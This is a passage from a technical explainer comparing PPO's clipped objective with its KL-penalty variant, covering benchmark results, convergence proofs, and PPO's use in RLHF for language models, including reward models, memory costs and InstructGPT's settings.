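The learning rate and the number of gradient steps determine how far the policy can move from the old one, and clipping reduces how far it does move. As more samples leave the clip range, fewer contribute gradients, which weakens the push away from the old policy. PPO can therefore use a higher learning rate and more epochs than would work with the unclipped surrogate. The choice of clip range matters too, since Beukman and colleagues could not make up for a loose limit by tuning the learning rate.

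Theory has not yet explained how much clipping contributes compared with PPO's other components. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* describes the benefits of clipping as poorly understood. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes PPO's stability to cautious updates, normalisation, advantage estimation and careful monitoring together, rather than to clipping alone.

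### Stopping early

If the new policy moves too far because of too many gradient steps, an algorithm can measure how far it has moved and stop at a threshold. Sun and colleagues' Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO) does this while maximising the surrogate objective without clipping. After each epoch, it computes the average of $|r_t - 1|$ over samples from the batch. If the average exceeds 0.25, it stops updating on that batch and collects new data. An average of 0.25 means that about an eighth of the probability has moved between actions.

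ESPO clearly outperformed PPO and TRPO on the ant, the walker and two humanoid tasks, and on three harder humanoid tasks from another benchmark, with five runs per method. ESPO also kept the ratios much closer to 1 than clipping did. It was sensitive to its threshold, although 0.25 worked well across tasks. On the ant, PPO with ten parallel workers did better than ESPO with one, and about as well as ESPO with ten, so some of ESPO's advantage may disappear when each update has more data.

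Early stopping at a KL threshold of 0.01 also improved PPO with the clipped objective considerably on four of the MuJoCo tasks and kept the ratios within bounds. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, however, had found that early stopping slowed PPO down, so the benefit probably depends on the threshold and on how many epochs PPO would otherwise run. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* gives a theoretical reason to combine early stopping with clipping. Limiting the divergence keeps most ratios near 1, so clipping drops fewer samples and distorts the gradient less.

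### Pulling the policy back

Other solutions keep the fixed number of epochs but change the objective so that samples outside the limit produce a gradient that pushes them back toward it. Wang and colleagues tested three such objectives.

The first, rollback, reverses the slope of the clipped objective outside the range. For a good action whose ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, the contribution becomes

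$$\big[(1+\alpha)(1+\epsilon) - \alpha r_t\big] A_t,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and an advantage of 1, a ratio of 1.5 contributes 1.11 instead of 1.2, so the sample gains from moving back. An infinite $\alpha$ would confine the exact maximum to the clip range.

KL-triggered clipping keeps the flat objective but drops a sample when KL(old, new) in its state exceeds a threshold, rather than when its ratio is out of range. This test responds to the hidden change in the three-action example. Some recent methods for language models use a similar test. Truly PPO combines the two ideas. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence in a state when that divergence exceeds the threshold and the sample's contribution has not fallen below its starting value.

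The table shows average rewards over the last 40% of training episodes, with ten runs per method. Higher is better, including for the negative scores on the reaching arm.

| Task | PPO | Rollback | KL-triggered clipping | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,511 | 6,857 |
| Reaching arm | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 116 | 99 | 94 |
| Half cheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,047 | 5,159 |
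| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 2,963 | 3,264 |
| Walker | 3,276 | 3,850 | 3,635 | 4,085 |

All three fixes kept the new policy closer to the old one than PPO did, by the measure each targeted, and Truly PPO earned more reward than PPO on five of the six tasks. Its gains were largest on the walker (about 25%) and the hopper (about 15%), and under 4% on the humanoid. Truly PPO usually performed better than KL-triggered clipping even though it allowed slightly larger divergences on some tasks, so the tightest limit on divergence did not give the best performance.

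Xie and colleagues' Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) replaces clipping with a smooth penalty. Each sample contributes

$$r_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(r_t - 1)^2.$$

This objective peaks at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$ for a good action and $1-\epsilon$ for a bad one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 1, its slope is 1 at the start of the update, 0.5 at a ratio of 1.1 and zero at 1.2. At 1.5 the slope is −1.5, which pushes the ratio back down more strongly than the initial slope pushed it up, whereas PPO's slope there would be zero.

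SPO's advantage was clearest in deep networks. Xie and colleagues trained policies with three and seven layers on six MuJoCo tasks, without changing any other settings, and recorded the largest batch average of $|r_t - 1|$. With seven layers, that average was between 113 and 4,019 for PPO and below 0.2 for SPO, and SPO earned more reward on every task. With three layers, PPO earned more on three of the six tasks.

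PPO's averages of $|r_t - 1|$ can't be estimates of total variation, because the expected value on fresh actions from the old policy is never more than 2. An average in the thousands is almost impossible unless the network has fitted the particular actions in the batch and made some of them vastly more likely. That is a real failure, but part of the cause may be the learning rate, which Xie and colleagues did not retune for the deeper networks. Their results show that SPO tolerates a deeper network without retuning much better than PPO does, but they don't show that PPO can't train deep policies.

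Moalla and colleagues instead penalise changes in the policy network's internal features. Their penalty is the squared difference between the old and new inputs to the neurons of the last hidden layer, and in some runs of earlier layers too. It reduced violations of the clip range and eliminated the collapse on two Atari games. The penalty limits how much an update for one state affects the policy in other states, which a limit on each sample's ratio doesn't address.

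Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the most recent fix in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*. They derive the best policy whose ratios all stay within fixed bounds, then train the network to approximate it. They prove that adopting the exact policy would never reduce performance, but the proof doesn't cover the network's approximation. Their method generally matches or outperforms PPO on MuJoCo, Atari and more complex simulated robots.

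## Which of the two variants is better?

Neither variant is better on every kind of problem. Clipping had the highest score in the 2017 paper that introduced both, and it performed far better on one difficult robot task in a 2026 study. The KL penalty does better on small artificial problems with many actions or abrupt changes in reward. The convergence proofs do not settle the question, because they cover modified versions of both algorithms.

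### The 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared all the objectives on the same seven MuJoCo tasks. Two involve balancing a pendulum, one involves reaching with an arm, and the other four are swimming, hopping, walking and running. They ran each setting three times per task, for a total of 21 runs of one million time steps each. The scores cover the last 100 episodes of each run and are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

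| Objective | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited surrogate | none | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Clipping, the adaptive penalty and the fixed penalty all did much better than no limit, at least at the learning rate that all the runs shared. Engstrom and colleagues later got good results without clipping, mostly at much lower learning rates. The limits differed much less from one another. The best clip setting scored 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty, but the two variants' scores overlap. Clipping at 0.3 did worse than two of the three adaptive penalties and two of the four fixed ones.

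Schulman and colleagues reported the scores without error bars. If runs of the same task typically differed by 0.2 on this scale, the difference between two settings would have a standard error of about 0.06. Clipping's lead of 0.08 would be only slightly larger than that, and the gap of 0.02 between the best adaptive and best fixed penalties would be too small to be meaningful. They also tuned only the clip range, the penalty coefficient and the KL target. A KL penalty might work best with a different learning rate or number of epochs.

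These results justify choosing clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ for similar robot tasks. They are weak evidence that clipping is better in general.

### A wider gap on harder tasks

Colletti and Holzinger repeated the comparison in 2026 with five runs per task, again for a million time steps. They added the four-legged ant, the humanoid and two small control problems. The table shows the average reward over the last tenth of training, with the standard deviation across runs.

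| Task | Clipping | Fixed KL penalty | Adaptive KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 478 ± 18 | 484 ± 23 | 492 ± 9 |
| LunarLander | 107 ± 8 | 121 ± 12 | 125 ± 20 |
| Half cheetah | 1,955 ± 312 | 2,111 ± 1,066 | 2,207 ± 1,117 |
| Hopper | 2,598 ± 278 | 2,616 ± 208 | 2,236 ± 365 |
| Walker | 3,717 ± 425 | 3,995 ± 402 | 3,639 ± 374 |
| Humanoid | 660 ± 70 | 342 ± 31 | 553 ± 22 |
| Ant | 2,193 ± 361 | 16 ± 16 | 159 ± 86 |

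The fixed penalty had a slightly higher average than clipping on each of the first five tasks, though most of the differences are within the noise. Both penalties did worse than clipping on the humanoid and failed almost completely on the ant.

Colletti and Holzinger tuned the three methods on CartPole, the half cheetah and the hopper, then used the same settings everywhere. Clipping at 0.2 also worked on the ant, but the penalties did not, which is a practical advantage for clipping. The fixed penalty might have worked with another coefficient. That explanation is less convincing for the adaptive penalty, which is supposed to find its own coefficient, although its target of 0.02 may not have suited the ant.

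Their explanation is that a single coefficient has to serve the whole batch. A coefficient large enough to restrain a few extreme samples would also hold back the rest, whereas clipping acts only on samples outside the range. This is plausible, but it fits their humanoid data poorly. On that task, clipping eventually dropped more than half of each minibatch, so more than a few samples needed restraint. They did not test the explanation separately.

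### Many actions, one of them best

Hsu and colleagues looked beyond the usual benchmarks for problems where clipping would fail. One problem has a single state and up to 100 actions. Half the actions give a reward of 0, one gives 1, and the rest give 0.5, all with a little noise. Each batch contained 512 samples, and PPO made ten passes over it in minibatches of 32. A run counted as a success if the policy chose the best action at least 95% of the time after 50 batches.

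With 100 actions, PPO-Clip settled on actions worth 0.5 in about half of its 20 runs, while runs with either direction of the KL penalty converged reliably. These experiments used a deliberately high learning rate of 0.1 to make failures appear quickly. At a rate of 0.001, PPO-Clip failed less often, in 15% of runs, but all 20 runs with a KL(new, old) penalty succeeded.

This is partly because the clip range is the same whatever the size of the advantage. Suppose the policy starts uniform over 100 actions and the advantages are exact. The average reward is 0.255, so the best action has an advantage of 0.745 and the mediocre ones have 0.245. The table compares the nearest maximum of the clipped objective, for $\epsilon = 0.2$, with an exact update under a KL(new, old) penalty. The penalty coefficient is 1.3, so that the KL divergence is about 0.02 in both cases.

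| Actions | Ratio after clipping | Ratio after KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with reward 0 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 49 with reward 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 1 with reward 1 | 1.20 | 1.74 |

The two updates have almost the same effect on the bad and mediocre actions, but only the KL penalty favours the best one. Each further update with the same coefficient multiplies the best action's probability relative to a mediocre one's by 1.47, or by nearly seven over five updates. Clipping hardly separates the best action from the mediocre ones while they all have positive advantages. The mediocre actions' advantage turns negative only once the best action is more likely than all the zero-reward actions combined.

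Hsu and colleagues emphasise that when the best action is missing from the data, the clipped objective raises the probability of mediocre actions as far as the clipping range allows, which lowers the probability of everything else, including the best action. The next batch is then less likely to contain the best action, and the process repeats. A uniform policy over 100 actions would miss the best one in only 0.6% of batches of 512, but in 72% of minibatches of 32, so many gradient steps would lower its probability from the start. The KL divergence also covers actions that are not in the batch, so a KL penalty discourages the policy from making them much less likely.

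With 1,000 actions, the KL penalty found the best action in about 30% of runs and clipping in under 10%. Each setting had only 20 runs, so this is about six successes against at most one, which is too few to measure the gap well. The penalty's decline is unsurprising, because a uniform policy over 1,000 actions does not sample the best action in 60% of full batches, and limiting the update cannot reinforce an action that the policy never tries.

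The Atari benchmark could not have exposed this weakness, because its games have 3 to 18 actions. Still, a problem with one state and a deliberately high learning rate is weak evidence of how often clipping fails this way elsewhere.

### A reward with sharp edges

In another of Hsu and colleagues' problems, the action is a single real number. The reward is 1 for actions between −1.0 and −0.8 and zero elsewhere, again with noise. The policy is a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation. Under PPO-Clip, the policy moved into the rewarded interval and narrowed, but after about ten batches it drifted out again and lost the reward.

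The failure comes from combining clipping with a normal distribution. If an action lies $k$ standard deviations from the mean, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the mean has size $k/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. At two standard deviations, this is 2 when $\sigma = 1$ and 40 when $\sigma = 0.05$. As the policy narrows, a few unusual actions can cause a very large step, and clipping does not reverse a step that has already moved the probability ratio outside the clipping range.

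If the mean jumps to −0.5 while $\sigma$ is 0.05, the nearest rewarded action is six standard deviations away. The policy's training signal is then only noise, and it has almost no chance of recovering. A KL penalty reduces this problem because it can pull the policy back after such a jump.

PPO-Clip also avoided the failure, without any KL penalty, when the policy used a Beta distribution. A Beta distribution covers a bounded interval, and its gradients weight the sampled actions more evenly. The example is therefore evidence against combining clipping with the original distribution, and only partly against clipping itself.

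The problem is hard to see in MuJoCo because its tasks have sensible limits on the actions and their rewards mostly change smoothly. Many implementations also use the same standard deviation for all states, so it shrinks more slowly.

Hsu and colleagues then compared the variants on eight MuJoCo tasks with Beta policies, using ten runs per task. The KL penalty performed as well as clipping or better on most tasks. The humanoid was again an exception, and they suggest that it needed its own tuning. They used a fixed coefficient of 3 for every task, so the penalty was competitive even without the adaptation rule. Their tasks did not include the ant, where the penalties did so badly in 2026.

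Hsu and colleagues conclude that clipping's advantage is limited to MuJoCo tasks with normally distributed actions. Colletti and Holzinger's results fit that conclusion, since all their robot tasks used normally distributed actions. Nobody has yet shown whether a Beta policy would fix the KL penalty's poor performance on the ant task.

### What the proofs cover

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, proved the first rate at which a form of PPO with neural networks approaches the best possible policy. They analyse the KL-penalised variant as a kind of mirror descent. Their proof tracks the divergence between the best policy and the current one. Leaving out approximation errors, update $k$ satisfies

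$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\text{gap}_k}{\beta_k} \le \mathrm{KL}(\text{best}, \pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{best}, \pi_{k+1}) + \frac{M}{\beta_k^2}.$$

The gap is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and policy $k$, and $M$ depends on how large the estimated action values can be. A large gap therefore forces the policy to move closer to the best one, apart from a small error. When the inequality is summed over $K$ updates, the divergences cancel except at the two ends. The initial divergence is at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, because training starts from a uniform policy. Setting every coefficient to $\beta\sqrt{K}$ then gives

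$$\min_k \text{gap}_k \le \frac{\beta^2\log|\mathcal{A}| + M}{(1-\gamma)\,\beta\sqrt{K}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of updates halves the bound. The bound applies to the best policy the run produces, which may not be the last one. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $M$ and on the approximation errors, which differ between problems. Liu and colleagues think this explains why Schulman and colleagues found the coefficient hard to choose.

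Unlike PPO-Penalty, the algorithm in the theorem penalises KL(new, old) and uses a coefficient chosen in advance, with a larger value for a longer run. It computes the ideal new policy from a formula and trains a network to match it on actions drawn uniformly at random, whereas PPO-Penalty takes gradient steps on the penalised objective. The theorem also requires a finite set of actions and extremely wide two-layer networks. The required width of the policy network grows with the sixth power of $K$. A 2017 robot run had about 488 updates, and $488^6$ is more than $10^{16}$, before including the other factors in the formula. Schulman and colleagues used a network with 64 units in each hidden layer.

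Convergence proofs took longer for clipping than for the KL penalty. Döring and colleagues attribute the scarcity of theory about PPO to clipping, the reuse of data and the bias of the surrogate. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* gave the first proofs of global convergence for a version of PPO-Clip. One of them shows that a policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every state converges to the best policy if its advantages are exact and every action in every state keeps appearing in the batches forever. The failure with 100 actions is consistent with this result, because the policy there stops sampling the best action.

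Huang and colleagues proved the other result, which covers wide two-layer networks and has the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate as the KL result, where $T$ is the number of updates. The clip range affects only the constant in front of the rate. They found this surprising because the penalty coefficient does affect the rate in the KL theory.

For long runs, the theorem describes an algorithm whose steps are too small for clipping to act. Each update consists of a fixed number of inner steps, and the convergence rate is fastest when their size is $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of updates. With ten inner steps, 10,000 updates and advantages no larger than 1, an update can multiply a probability by at most about 1.11 and at least about 0.90, so no ratio reaches the edge of a clipping range from 0.8 to 1.2. In a longer run the steps are smaller still.

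Two results from late 2026 have a similar limitation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* includes a guarantee for an algorithm with both clipping and a KL penalty. The penalty bounds the ratios, so clipping never affects the gradient if the clip range is wide enough, and the paper acknowledges that its guarantee shows no extra benefit from clipping. A second guarantee allows clipping to affect the gradient, but does not limit how many gradient steps each update might need.

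*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* is closer to practice, since it includes a learned value model, generalized advantage estimation and several steps on each batch. It assumes that the average KL(old, new) stays below a budget $\kappa$ after every gradient step, which PPO-Clip alone does not ensure. It also assumes that no action's probability falls below a fixed minimum. The bound on the squared policy gradient then contains the error

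$$8G^2A_{\max}^2\,\kappa\left[(1+\sqrt{H})^2 + (1+1/\epsilon)^2\right],$$

where $G$ bounds the gradient of the log-probability, $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage and $H$ is the length of an episode. The last term comes from clipping. Its factor $(1+1/\epsilon)^2$ is 36 for $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 121 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, so a tighter clip range makes the guarantee worse. In this analysis the KL budget keeps the policy close to the old one, and clipping contributes only bias.

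The paper proves that the policy gradient becomes small, which is a weaker result than convergence to the best policy. In the 100-action problem, a policy that almost always picks a mediocre action also has a gradient close to zero. The analysis does not cover neural PPO without these restrictions.

| Source | Algorithm | What it proves | Conditions furthest from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | KL penalty | best policy, rate $1/\sqrt{K}$ | enormous networks, regression instead of PPO's gradient steps |
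| *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, separate probabilities | clipping | best policy in the limit | exact advantages, every action sampled forever |
| *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, networks | clipping | best policy, rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ | very wide networks, steps that shrink with the length of the run |
| *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis* | clipping with a KL budget | small policy gradient | budget met at every step, minimum action probability |

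The KL penalty has better theoretical support than clipping, because its proofs rely on the penalty itself. The proofs for clipping rely mostly on small steps or a separate limit on the KL divergence, and none of them explains why clipping succeeds with the step sizes people use in practice.

### Is clipping a KL penalty in disguise?

Colletti and Holzinger argue that the two variants are less different than they seem. The old policy stays fixed during an update, so a penalty on KL(old, new) amounts to adding a multiple of $\log\pi_{\text{new}}$ for each sampled action. They let the multiple $\beta_t$ differ between samples, which gives the objective

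$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[r_t A_t + \beta_t \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The algorithm recalculates $\beta_t$ at every step but treats it as a constant when differentiating. One sample's gradient is then

$$(r_t A_t + \beta_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If $\beta_t = -r_t A_t$ for the samples that clipping would drop and $\beta_t = 0$ for the others, the gradient equals that of the clipped objective, except when a ratio is exactly at the edge of the range, where the clipped objective has a kink.

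The identity is correct, but it holds because $\beta_t$ is defined to cancel the gradient of every dropped sample. Any rule for discarding samples could be written as a "KL penalty" in the same way. For example, an algorithm that discarded a random tenth of its data could set $\beta_t = -r_t A_t$ for those samples, but it would not be a trust region method.

The sign of the coefficient is another problem. A real KL penalty has a positive coefficient, but a good action with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.3 gets $\beta_t = -1.3$, which rewards divergence. A bad action with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.7 gets $\beta_t = 0.7$, which does have the sign of a penalty. Colletti and Holzinger consider both signs consistent with a trust region, because each opposes the direction in which the sample was moving. But each coefficient is just large enough to cancel the sample's gradient without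 reversing it.

In the earlier overshoot example, with advantages of 4 and −4, an ordinary penalty brought the better action's probability back from 0.88 to 0.72 in one step. The per-sample version has coefficients of about −7.0 for the better action and 1.0 for the worse one. These cancel both gradients, so the probability stays at 0.88, as it does under PPO-Clip.

In Colletti and Holzinger's experiments, the per-sample version and PPO-Clip had identical means and standard deviations on all seven tasks. This confirms that their code implements the identity correctly, but it isn't evidence that clipping behaves like an ordinary KL penalty. On the ant task, ordinary KL penalties scored 16 and 159, while PPO-Clip scored 2,193.

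The identity may be more useful for designing new objectives. For example, if $\beta_t$ changed gradually at the edge of the range instead of suddenly, the result would be a softer form of clipping. Colletti and Holzinger leave such variants to future work.

### Why clipping became the default

Schulman and colleagues recommended clipping because it scored best, and later software adopted it. By 2020, according to Hsu and colleagues, clipping was so standard that descriptions of experiments often did not mention it.

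Clipping is also easier to use. It needs only the probabilities of the sampled actions and has no coefficient to carry from one batch to the next. Unlike a penalty coefficient, a clip range such as 0.2 doesn't have to be rescaled when rewards are larger or smaller.

PPO-Clip's early lead then influenced how the two variants were compared. Developers tuned learning rates, numbers of epochs and other defaults for PPO-Clip, and later comparisons often started from those defaults, as Colletti and Holzinger's did. Even the study of 250,000 agents by Andrychowicz and colleagues never tested the KL penalty on its own. Most comparisons also used MuJoCo or Atari, where the failures that Hsu and colleagues found do not appear. Hsu and colleagues suggest that researchers may have ruled out the KL penalty too soon, based on early MuJoCo experiments.

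## How does PPO train a language model on human preferences?

The robot and Atari tasks in the earlier comparisons come with a reward, such as distance covered or points scored, but no formula measures how good a summary is or how helpful an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses written by people, then train the reward model on human comparisons of responses. Finally, PPO trains the fine-tuned model to earn higher scores from the reward model.

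### A response as an episode

A language model's state is the text so far, beginning with the prompt, and its action is the next token. In the setting described by Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, each new token is added to the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state. An episode is one response, which ends when the model generates an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward model scores the response once, at the end.

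A language model chooses among many more actions than an Atari player, who has at most 18. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train GPT-2, which chooses among 50,257 tokens at every step. A simulated robot usually starts with nearly random movements, but a language model can already write fluent text before PPO training begins, and the training can destroy that ability.

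One can also treat the whole response as a single action, but PPO still works token by token because it uses a probability ratio and an advantage for each token.

### The reward model

Labellers compare responses because people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score $S(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

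$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(x, y_1) - S(x, y_2))}}.$$

If two responses score 1.0 and 0.2, the model predicts a 69% probability that a person will choose the first. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.37 if the person chose the first response and 1.17 if they chose the second.

Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these predictions, so the comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale. When training OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

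Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same training step.

In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. PPO therefore maximises a score that wrongly predicts the labellers' choices in more than a quarter of comparisons.

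### One iteration with four models

*OPPO* (2025) describes a standard training step, which uses four models:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in the batch. The algorithm stores the probability of every sampled token.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, computes the probability that it would have given each token.
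4. The value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.
5. The algorithm combines these outputs into a reward and an advantage for each token.
6. The policy takes gradient steps on the clipped objective, and the value model takes gradient steps to reduce its prediction error.

The old policy is not a fifth model, because the clipped objective needs only the probabilities stored in the first step.

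The two trained models take up far more memory than the two frozen ones. *HybridFlow* (2024) explains that the reward and reference models store only their parameters, since they never compute gradients. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen model and 16 for a trained one, which cover the weights, a master copy of them, the gradients and the running averages that Adam keeps. The table applies these figures to four models with seven billion parameters each.

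| Model | Output | Usual starting point | Trained by PPO? | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | probabilities of the next token | fine-tuned model | yes | 112 GB |
| Value model | expected remaining reward | reward model | yes | 112 GB |
| Reward model | one score per response | trained on comparisons | no | 14 GB |
| Reference model | probabilities of the next token | fine-tuned model | no | 14 GB |

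The total is 252 GB, compared with 112 GB for ordinary fine-tuning of one model. This excludes activations, the intermediate results that a network keeps for computing gradients. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates 280 GB, allowing 18 bytes per trained parameter. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimates about 220 GB for a model of this size, nearly half of it for activations.

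Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the memory needed. It freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Switching off the added weights turns the policy back into the reference model and the value model back into the reward model, so separate frozen copies are unnecessary. Santacroce and colleagues went further and ran all four models on one base network. Their average win rate against the other methods in the study, as judged by GPT-4, was 55.5% when the policy and value model had separate added weights and 46.5% when they shared one set. Separate parameters also worked better in the robot experiments.

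Training the value model also takes time. In Li and colleagues' runs on math problems with a four-billion-parameter model, a typical PPO step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generating responses, 160 for updating the policy and 151 for updating the value model. Their setup had no reference model and used a program instead of a reward model to check answers, so a full preference-training step would also have to run both of those models.

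### The reward for each token

The reward that PPO maximises combines the score with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For token $t$ of a response that ends at token $T$, it is

$$R_t = -\beta_{\text{ref}} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} S(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy in the numerator is the old policy because that is the one that generated the response. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose it is 0.1, the response has three tokens and the reward model gives it a score of 1.0:

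| Token | Log-ratio to the reference model | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | – | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The second token gets a small bonus because it is less likely under the policy than under the reference model. A single token's penalty can therefore be negative, but the sum of a response's log-ratios, averaged over responses sampled from the policy, equals KL(policy, reference), which can't be negative. The total reward here is 0.94, the score minus 0.1 times the summed log-ratio of 0.6.

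Generalized advantage estimation then turns these rewards into advantages. If the value model predicts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 before the three tokens, with no discounting and $\lambda = 0.95$, the one-step prediction errors are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15, and the advantages are 0.32, 0.25 and 0.15. All three advantages are positive, so all three tokens become more likely, including the first and third, whose penalties reduced their advantages only slightly.

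In a long response, the advantages of the early tokens depend heavily on the value model. With $\lambda = 0.95$, an error in the value model's prediction at the end of a 1,000-token response has practically no weight in the first token's advantage. The early tokens' advantages therefore reflect whether the response was good only if the value model can predict the score from early in the text.

### Two limits on the policy

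This procedure compares the policy with two earlier versions of itself, the old policy and the reference model. For each token, the clipped objective multiplies a probability ratio $r_t$ by an advantage $A_t$. The ratio is computed using the old policy, and the reference model affects the advantage through the rewards.

| | Clipping | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | new policy with old policy | old policy with reference model |
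| Baseline changes | after every batch | normally never |
| Enters the loss through | the probability ratio | the reward, and so the advantage |
| Discourages | a large change in one update | drift over the whole run |
| Part of PPO in 2017 | yes | no |

Clipping and the KL penalty cannot replace each other. Suppose that each of ten updates makes some token 15% more likely in a given context. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping affects none of the updates, because the ratio resets to 1 with each batch. After ten updates, the token is about four times as likely as under the reference model. Its log-ratio is then 1.4, so with $\beta_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.14 each time the policy uses the token.

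The reference penalty does little to limit a single update, because the algorithm computes the rewards, including this penalty, once per batch and holds them fixed during the gradient steps. If one of those steps moves the policy too far, the penalty doesn't change until the next batch, but the KL term in PPO-Penalty can pull the policy back within the same update.

Descriptions of RLHF sometimes merge PPO's KL penalty with the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Zhu and colleagues, for example, cite the 2017 PPO paper among the sources for adapting the penalty coefficient to the policy's distance from the initial language model. The 2017 rule uses the distance from the old policy, and that paper has no reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar rule in 2019 with the distance from a frozen language model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou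 and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two penalties separate by defining PPO's clipped and penalised objectives relative to the old policy and adding the reference penalty to the reward.

Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing the old policy with the reference model in the probability ratio throughout training. They expected serious harm but saw only fluctuations late in training. Combining this change with the reference penalty made training more stable but reduced final performance. This is what we would expect if clipping then limited the policy's total drift from the reference model as well as the size of each update.

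### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model about 33,000 and PPO about 31,000. Most of these prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API.

All three policies used a reward model and a value model with six billion parameters each. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could predict preferences more accurately, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. The smaller models also saved a lot of computation. By the accounting above, the policy and reference model would need about 3,150 GB at the largest size, and the value and reward models only 108 GB. Using 175 billion parameters for all four would have raised the total to 6,300 GB.

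The table compares the PPO settings with those in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts.

| Setting | InstructGPT | Summarisation replication |
|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion |
| Responses in the whole run | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
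| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Minibatches per epoch | 8 | 1 |
| Epochs | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 8 | 4 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| β_ref | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Discount factor γ | 1 | 1 |

InstructGPT's PPO stage took only about 4,000 gradient steps, compared with 156,000 in a standard MuJoCo run. Each response contributed to only one step, so the probability ratios for its tokens could move away from 1 only through earlier steps on other responses in the same batch. Clipping therefore probably had much less effect than in robot training.

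The first PPO runs made the models worse at some standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues countered this by mixing in gradients from GPT-3's original training text. The full objective was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S(x, y) - \beta_{\text{ref}} \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + 27.8\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right],$$

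where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as responses. The mixture greatly reduced the losses on these tasks and made little difference to how much labellers liked the responses. InstructGPT usually refers to the models trained this way.

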